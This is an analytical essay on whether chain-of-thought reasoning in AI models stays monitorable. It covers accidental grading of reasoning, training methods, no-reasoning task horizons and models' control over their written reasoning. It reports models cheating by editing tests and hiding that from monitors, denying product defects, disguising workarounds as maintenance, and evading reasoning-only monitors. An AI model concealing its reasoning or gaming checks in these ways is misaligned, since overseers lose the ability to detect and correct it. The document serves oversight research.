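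A model can also inherit habits from its predecessors. Early in training, Claude Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

For agents, the line between reasoning and output is unclear. An agent writes to users, other agents and its tools while it works, and developers have to grade much of this text because it has effects in the world. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one researcher guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of pressure from training. On this view, an important cause is that the models don't strongly distinguish thinking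 from output and sometimes think in the output, where graders see it. The researcher thinks such pressure mostly affects reasoning that a model writes out of habit, not reasoning it needs to write.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have policies against grading the chain of thought, with some exceptions, and both have broken them by accident.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research counts two earlier lapses at Anthropic. A separate error exposed the chain of thought in far fewer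 episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and graders had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not made its priorities clear.

Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a side task without being noticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, up from about 0% for earlier models. A more capable model might have improved at this even without the error.

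In August, Anthropic published new estimates of how often graders had seen a model's reasoning during training. The commentator Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this happened in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Zvi treats these figures as lower bounds, because Anthropic had repeatedly believed it had fixed almost every leak and then found more. He also reports that Anthropic now thinks the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, though it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

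The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 samples look normal is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so the same check would almost certainly have missed it. For rare errors, Redwood Research proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in a finished run and checks whether the reward changes.

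OpenAI discovered its own lapse when it built a system to scan past training runs for this problem. Graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models, including 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small, because access to the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' rewards and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got about the same score.

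Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the lapse would otherwise have caused. But it also describes damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the graders marked down only those. They would have penalized 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015 of all runs, or 15 in a million. (Redwood Research gives ten times that figure, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Frontier training is so extensive that even these few penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

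Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed some disclosure of this sort. Even if it did, Redwood would expect the model's reasoning to reveal most attempts at a harmful action.

### The case for leaving reasoning unsupervised

OpenAI's main defense against this problem has been to reward outcomes without grading the reasoning, which keeps λ as close to zero as possible. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that a chain of thought trained in this way has "no direct incentive in training to hide any misaligned ideas or objectives". The company can then monitor the part of the model's ability that comes from written reasoning. As reasoning makes the model more capable, monitors also have more to read. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to remove any reason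 to train it to look presentable.

Pachocki does not claim that the model will write down every bad tendency. Tendencies that don't depend on written reasoning may never appear in the text.

Leaving the reasoning alone also does not reduce cheating, because at λ = 0 a cheat still earns 1.0 and honest work 0.6. To do that, developers have to change the outcome reward, for instance by repairing the task so that the cheat no longer works. Anthropic took another approach after an early version of Mythos Preview behaved badly in internal use. It added training tasks that reward the model only for avoiding the bad behavior, not for completing the task, so the model gains no outcome reward from covert misconduct.

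According to Pachocki, OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools, many of which need supervision. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They are also becoming much more capable without any written reasoning.

Mixing reasoning with graded messages makes it harder to keep λ at zero, and the other two changes reduce what an agent loses by staying silent. The three changes matter most together, because an agent that loses nothing by cheating silently still gains nothing from silence unless something penalizes openness. But indirect pressure and accidents probably keep λ from ever being exactly zero, and even a small penalty can favor silence for such an agent. The LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*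 adds other possible causes, including changes in model architecture and the amount of writing about chain-of-thought monitoring now in training data.

Reinforcement learning that puts no pressure on the reasoning can even make the reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, and instruction following (where a program can check whether a response meets stated requirements). They rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They then used the g-mean² score that OpenAI uses to measure how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer.

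Averaged over the two models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by −0.04 to +0.09 from its earlier peak. OpenAI had seen the same early rise, followed by little change, in two much larger runs. The early gains are somewhat inflated because Xiong and colleagues used the highest score from that period, and chance variation makes the highest score larger.

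Monitorability depended heavily on the training data. Training on instruction following produced the largest early gain and training on science the smallest. In one of the models, science training made the reasoning considerably less monitorable on programming questions and in tests of deliberate underperformance. Adding a stage of instruction-following training after the other subjects raised the peak monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other. The score sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the models improved at the tasks.

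Xiong and colleagues attribute the higher scores mainly to the models producing a narrower range of responses and attending more to the prompt, so the scores do not seem to show that the written reasoning had more control over the answer. A monitor may therefore learn more from the text after such training even if the written plan is no closer to the operative one.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

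Anwar and colleagues propose training the reasoning directly instead of leaving it alone, by rewarding the text for being informative about what the model goes on to do. Developers don't have to list the kinds of misbehavior they are worried about, and no monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn a particular monitor's weaknesses.

Their measure is the mutual information between the reasoning Z and the output O, given the prompt X. It is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt n times and score each answer like this:

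rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and output of attempt i, |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens, and π is the probability the model gives to an output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all n attempts.

With this score, an openly stated plan earns more reward than a vague one. Suppose the invoice agent makes four attempts and edits the test in one of them. If the agent writes in its reasoning for that attempt that it will edit the test, the edit might have a probability of 0.8 given that reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 0.3, so the score before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98. If its reasoning contains nothing relevant to the choice, the edit might have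 a probability of 0.3 given any of the four texts, and the score is log(0.3 / 0.3) = 0.

Anwar and colleagues made two additions. An average can rise because texts that were already clear become clearer, so they cap the scores of the top quarter, which directs the training toward the least informative reasoning. They also limit how far the model may move from its original mapping between reasoning and output:

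maximize R(θ) subject to D(π_θ(o | x, z) ‖ π_ref(o | x, z)) ≤ ε

R is the capped score, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, D measures the difference between the two models, and ε is the limit on that difference. The limit penalizes the model for changing what a given text leads to. Without it, the model could raise its score by giving ordinary phrases private meanings.

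They tested the method on three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative. The first was the GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason briefly. On the science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%, and simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well.

The second was a small coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating while hiding this from a monitor. The third was a customer-support model that denied product defects. Nobody had rewarded it for hiding its reasoning. It had begun to do so after training on documents that described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. In the table, which gives results from Anwar and colleagues, the last column multiplies the rate of misbehavior by the share of it that the monitor missed:

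| Model | Runs with misbehavior | Share of these the monitor caught | Undetected misbehavior, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

(The customer-support figures cover only the runs in which the product had a defect.)

The customer-support result is very strong, but in the coding test the monitor still caught only 37.4% of the remaining cheats. It also wrongly flagged 3.9% of the honest runs, so its g-mean² score was about 0.374 × 0.961 = 0.36, not far above the 0.25 of a coin toss. Most of the benefit came from the model cheating less. The share of genuine solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model began to write the kind of reasoning that had led to correct programs even before this training. Rewarding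 long reasoning produced texts of about the same length, but the monitor then caught only 3.9% of the cheats.

The limit on D helped in the coding test. Without it, the monitor caught more of the cheats (54.5%), but it also flagged 20.1% of the honest runs, and the model wrote genuine solutions only 20.7% of the time.

Before the training, the coding model often described a general solution in its reasoning and then wrote a program that worked only for the visible tests. Afterward, the reasoning more often described the program that the model wrote. Anwar and colleagues saw a related change on three sets of harmful requests, in models that had not been degraded. The reasoning less often contained a plan to comply that the answer did not follow, and monitors became better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. These results are direct evidence that training can bring a written plan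 closer to the operative one.

A more obvious method is to reward the model when a monitor reads its reasoning and correctly predicts what it does. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this brought only limited and inconsistent gains. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. The model earns 4 points when the monitor correctly detects a target behavior, such as deliberate underperformance, loses 2 when the monitor is wrong, and earns nothing when the monitor correctly finds that the behavior is absent. Under this reward alone, the model earns more by underperforming openly than by doing its best, and the paper acknowledges that the reward does not guarantee that the model stays accurate on ordinary tasks.

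Mutual-information training avoids that problem, but Anwar and colleagues tested it on single answers. For an agent that takes dozens of actions, producing and scoring several alternative continuations at each step would take much more compute. They also don't know how well the gains would last through further training or hold up against a model trying to evade monitors.

The method is also less effective for reported reasons than for reported steps. The invoice agent might write that the expected total must be a typing error, or that it wants the test to pass by any means. A reader can predict the edit equally well from either explanation, so both earn the same score, although at most one gives the real reason.

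## How stronger models plan with less text and control it better

A written plan can become a worse source for plan reports even if no training signal applies to its text. As models grow stronger, they can do more of a task without writing anything, and they get better at controlling what they write. Both changes were unusually large in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Pachocki cited both among his reasons for expecting less from monitoring.

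### Timing a model that may not write

The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without writing any reasoning. To measure it, researchers collect problems, estimate how long each one takes a person, and make the model answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of 43 benchmarks built for this purpose. Success usually falls as the human time rises, so researchers fit a curve, which can be written like this:

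p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, p(t) is 1/2. If h is 20 minutes and b is 1, the model solves 80% of five-minute tasks and 20% of eighty-minute ones. The minutes measure only how hard the task is for people, since the model answers almost at once.

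The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, measured the horizon on mathematics competition problems. It was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Institute warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure, because Astra could have recalled some answers if the problems or similar ones were in its training data. In December the Institute put the horizon at about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

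A second estimate covers more than mathematics. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 benchmarks, including puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage. Astra scored at least 98% on ten, which left too few hard tasks to show where it stops succeeding. Fitting the usual curve to the 31 benchmarks with one-token answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve was so flat that the data gave no useful upper limit. The post therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. This lowers the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

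One commenter objected that nothing in the data shows Astra would fail every task that long, and wouldn't have been surprised by 60% success on tasks of two to four hours. The commenter would say only that the horizon is probably "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The objection seems right. The upper limit comes from assuming that Astra would fail all those tasks, so the match with the Institute's 30.9 minutes is weaker confirmation than it looks.

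The raw scores, which don't depend on the imaginary benchmarks, improved greatly. Astra matched or beat the earlier model GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. The score rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, and from 63% to 100% on a task where each item must be looked up to find the next, through up to ten links.

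Astra's horizon varies widely from one kind of task to another:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |

Tower of London is a standard psychological test of planning, in which the player moves colored balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Astra's horizon is around a minute or less on this test and on chess puzzles, which also require working out a series of moves. This may be partly because people are quick at puzzles they can picture, which makes the human times short. But the pattern also fits the theoretical argument that planning is hard to compress into a fixed number of layers. The 30.9-minute figure for mathematics therefore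 probably overstates how far ahead Astra can plan without text. Even so, Astra's planning scores are roughly double those of GPT-5.5.

### Where the extra reasoning happens

In its November 2026 study of the whole training process, OpenAI found that models reason better without text when their base model has lower perplexity. The base model is the network after it has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

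perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)), summed over N tokens

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

The link with unwritten reasoning makes sense, because each prediction happens in a single forward pass. If a textbook skips three lines of algebra, the network has to do something equivalent to those lines in that pass to predict the result. Some of the improvement in prediction will come from knowing more facts, and some from doing more work per pass. Developers want lower perplexity from pretraining in general, so they can't easily give up this source of unwritten reasoning and still build better models.

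OpenAI's study also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without text. Recurrent depth, in which the network runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, could do this. If a 60-layer network runs its middle 20 layers five times, a result passes through 20 + 5 × 20 + 20 = 140 layers before the next token, with no added parameters or text. Results from layer 40 return to layer 21 as activations rather than as written tokens.

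DRC, the Sokoban agent, is a small example of a network that improves its plans this way without writing anything. A language model with recurrent depth could run more rounds on harder problems. This would undermine the argument from necessity where it is strongest, because a harder task would no longer require a longer text.

Recurrent depth is unlikely to explain most of Astra's improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, so they could be running their layers about twice, but not ten times.

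A network can also get more computation out of text that contains no reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which the user's message ended with a plain count ("1, 2, 3..."). Adding 500 of these numbers raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more token positions to compute in, though no more layers. They made little difference on several other benchmarks, and on a numerical test of strategic scheming, adding even ten numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points. Still, the mathematics result shows that readers can't tell from the apparent topic of the surrounding text how much a model has worked out.

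### Writing less when writing is allowed

The tests above prevent the model from writing. In ordinary use, Astra can write freely but often writes little. OpenAI ran Astra through Guan and colleagues' monitoring tests, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. Most of the difference came from chains of thought that were short or empty. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. OpenAI concludes that Astra both needs to put its reasoning into words less and tends to do so less.

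In a few tests, Astra's text was less informative even at the same length. When a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for the answer. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modularization, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning but does not regard it as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

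Wording of this kind would make the invoice agent harder to supervise. The plan line "update the test to match current rounding behavior" names the agent's next step but describes a cheat as maintenance, so a supervisor approving forty such lines may well let it through.

Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's. In two of the tests, this was because Astra was more open, and its final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. In another, both models covertly passed on the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skillfully. Greater openness in final answers is of limited use for plan reports, which have to come before the action.

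### Control over the chain of thought

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought while still doing the task. Researchers measure it with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary problem with a rule about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to solve a physics question without using certain relevant words in its reasoning, or reason entirely in lowercase.

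When OpenAI published the first results in March 2026, models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. The company called this good news, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either. Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains shrank as size increased. More post-training and longer reasoning both reduced control.

Six months later, newer models showed more control over their chains of thought. Control depends heavily on length, so OpenAI compared chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule in 1.7% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In the UK AI Security Institute's own test, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

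OpenAI gives examples of how the models differ. In one task, the models had to solve a physics problem while reasoning in alternating capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to obey and then broke the rule. Sol seemed to try to avoid the rule by using mostly mathematical symbols. Astra solved the problem in alternating letters. In another task, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust floating in the air, and then answered correctly.

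Astra needed no written reasoning to answer the question about the white horse, because the question required only recall. The process that produced the answer left no trace in the text, so a supervisor who read the text would have learned only about the desk. A supervisor could miss a short plan in the same way if a model can form it without writing.

According to 凤凰网科技, the Institute limits its finding on control to tests with explicit instructions, and gives no figures for how often models shape their reasoning this way in real use. A model that can do this when instructed may not do it unasked, and OpenAI treats the measure as an early warning. But even if Astra never uses the ability, its supervisors lose one reason for trust that they had with GPT-5.5, which lacked the skill to fake an innocent-looking chain of thought. They have to judge instead what Astra is inclined to do, which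 is much harder to establish.

When told to avoid detection in tests, Astra could often get past monitors that read only its chain of thought. It seldom got past specialized monitors that also saw its actions, except when its task was to underperform.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needed to write out. It gave the model a software task and a secret mathematics problem, and asked it to hide the numerical answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. In this setting, Astra could solve some problems that Sol almost always failed, but a monitor with access to the whole record, looking for irrelevant mathematics, always detected the work. The result supports OpenAI's conclusion that Astra does not hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

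This is good evidence that the argument from necessity still holds for Astra where it applies, but weaker evidence about secret plans in general. The monitor was looking for a known kind of content, and mathematics stands out in the middle of a software repair. An agent planning a harmful change to the same software would reason about files, tests and permissions, as an honest agent would.

### Text that is hard to read or missing

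Even necessary text helps a supervisor only if they can access and understand it. The Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally follow it, but phrases with unclear meaning have become more common. Some of these phrases, such as terms from the rules a model works under, would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context.

The Institute based this finding on single exchanges. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra writes less legibly in the later turns of a long task. If this holds up, it would be a particular problem for supervising agents. An agent's opening plan is often out of date by turn forty, so the supervisor has to rely on the later notes, which would be the hardest to read.

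Outside OpenAI, most people who supervise an agent built on Astra see only a summary of its chain of thought, not the raw text. In the Institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The Institute had intended to use the summaries for monitoring in its own cyber evaluations. A company that relied on them would have nothing to quote when a summary was missing, even though the model had written its plan down.

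### The dispute over what changed

When OpenAI released Astra, it was still investigating why the model had so much more control over its text. It was fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought had not caused the increase, and quite confident that changes in architecture had not either. It found that control had risen together with the ability to work without text.

The November study, by Wang, Low and others at OpenAI, used the two abilities as rough stand-ins for monitorability. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. If OpenAI is right that monitorability falls as models get smarter, Astra's decline is mostly a by-product of general progress, and other developers should expect the same.

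Some critics blame OpenAI's choices more. Shortly before the release, Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, cited a report in The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a new technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus warned that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, and that within a year the chain of thought will very probably no longer do what the company needs.

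Nobody in this dispute thinks the decline is harmless. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called himself "deeply worried" by the trend and wrote that there is currently no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought.

Forecasters did not expect Astra's decline so soon, which suggests it was not simply the next step in a steady trend. The team that made the 37-benchmark estimate had also made a forecast from data running to April 2026. The opening of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* says the team's median prediction was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and that the team expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimates for Astra are even roughly right, it passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may have passed 30 minutes about three years early. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,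 2026), by the Institute's own researchers, also reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had anticipated.

So the change did exceed the published expectations. That alone doesn't establish the cause, because general capability may also have grown faster than expected. In that case, both sides could be partly right.

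The results on control are harder to explain by capability alone. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI notes had not happened with its earlier models. In March, OpenAI had found that training after the base model made models worse at controlling their reasoning. If Astra were only a bigger and better-trained version of those models, reinforcement learning should have reduced its control, or at least not raised it, so something else in its training was probably different. OpenAI's statement may rule out direct grading of the reasoning, but it doesn't cover indirect pressure, such as penalties on long reasoning or the grading of nearby text. Model-generated data could also explain the change, because a base model that has read many chains of thought may have learned to treat them as another style of writing that it can vary on request.

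OpenAI could test these explanations by training smaller models with and without each ingredient. If control comes with intelligence, developers will need another source of plan reports for their best models. If particular training choices cause it, developers can change them. OpenAI says it is looking into whether the increase can be reversed in future runs.

### Short, medium and long tasks

For a short task such as the invoice repair, Astra doesn't need a written plan and may write almost nothing. A supervisor who wants a plan report can order the agent to write one, and it will probably comply. But the agent didn't need that text to act, so the supervisor is in much the same position as with the second build, which had no plan to quote. This was largely true of earlier models too, but Astra's habit of writing things down anyway, which used to give supervisors some useful text without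 their having to ask, has weakened.

Medium tasks, which would take a person between a few minutes and an hour of thought, have changed most. The earlier example of a penalty on admissions gives a rough idea of how much. Honest work earned 0.6 there, so necessity protects the supervisor only if the cheat's success rate without text is below that. On the curve that includes the imaginary benchmarks (h = 18.7 minutes, b = 0.55), Astra's success rate without text falls to 0.6 on tasks of about 9 minutes. GPT-5.5, which has a horizon of 3 minutes, falls to 0.6 at about a minute and a half, assuming an equally steep curve.

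These figures are only illustrative, because they have the same weaknesses as the estimate and rest on the assumption that the cheat always works when the agent writes out its reasoning. But they show how a whole class of plans can lose its protection from one model to the next, even if developers don't change how they treat the text.

Agents still have a reason to write on medium tasks, because a horizon is the task length at which they succeed only 50% of the time. On the same curve, Astra reaches 80% success only on tasks of about a minute and a half. An agent that needs to be right nearly every time will do better if it reasons in writing. The written steps on a medium task are therefore likely to stay useful for the difficult parts. They are less likely to include simple decisions made along the way, such as skipping a check that takes too long.

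On long tasks, such as moving the billing system to a new database, the written plan keeps most of its value as a record of steps. These tasks require far more sequential reasoning than Astra can do between tokens, and OpenAI's mathematics test revealed no way for Astra to hide such reasoning. Control over the reasoning text also weakens as the text grows. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words.

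Commenters on the estimate of Astra's horizon disagreed about what a model could do unnoticed during such a task. One argued that even planning that would take a human four minutes is enough to wonder about escaping and choose harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that an agent could repeat this any number of times. Another replied that even 15 to 60 minutes' worth is not enough for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are moderately competent.

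Repetition helps a model less than the first commenter suggests, at least if the model has no recurrent link between tokens, because a scheme that builds on its own earlier results tends to leave traces in the text. But a standing motive doesn't have to build on earlier results, so the agent can form the motive "get the migration finished, whatever is in the audit log" again at every step, with far less than a minute's worth of thought each time.
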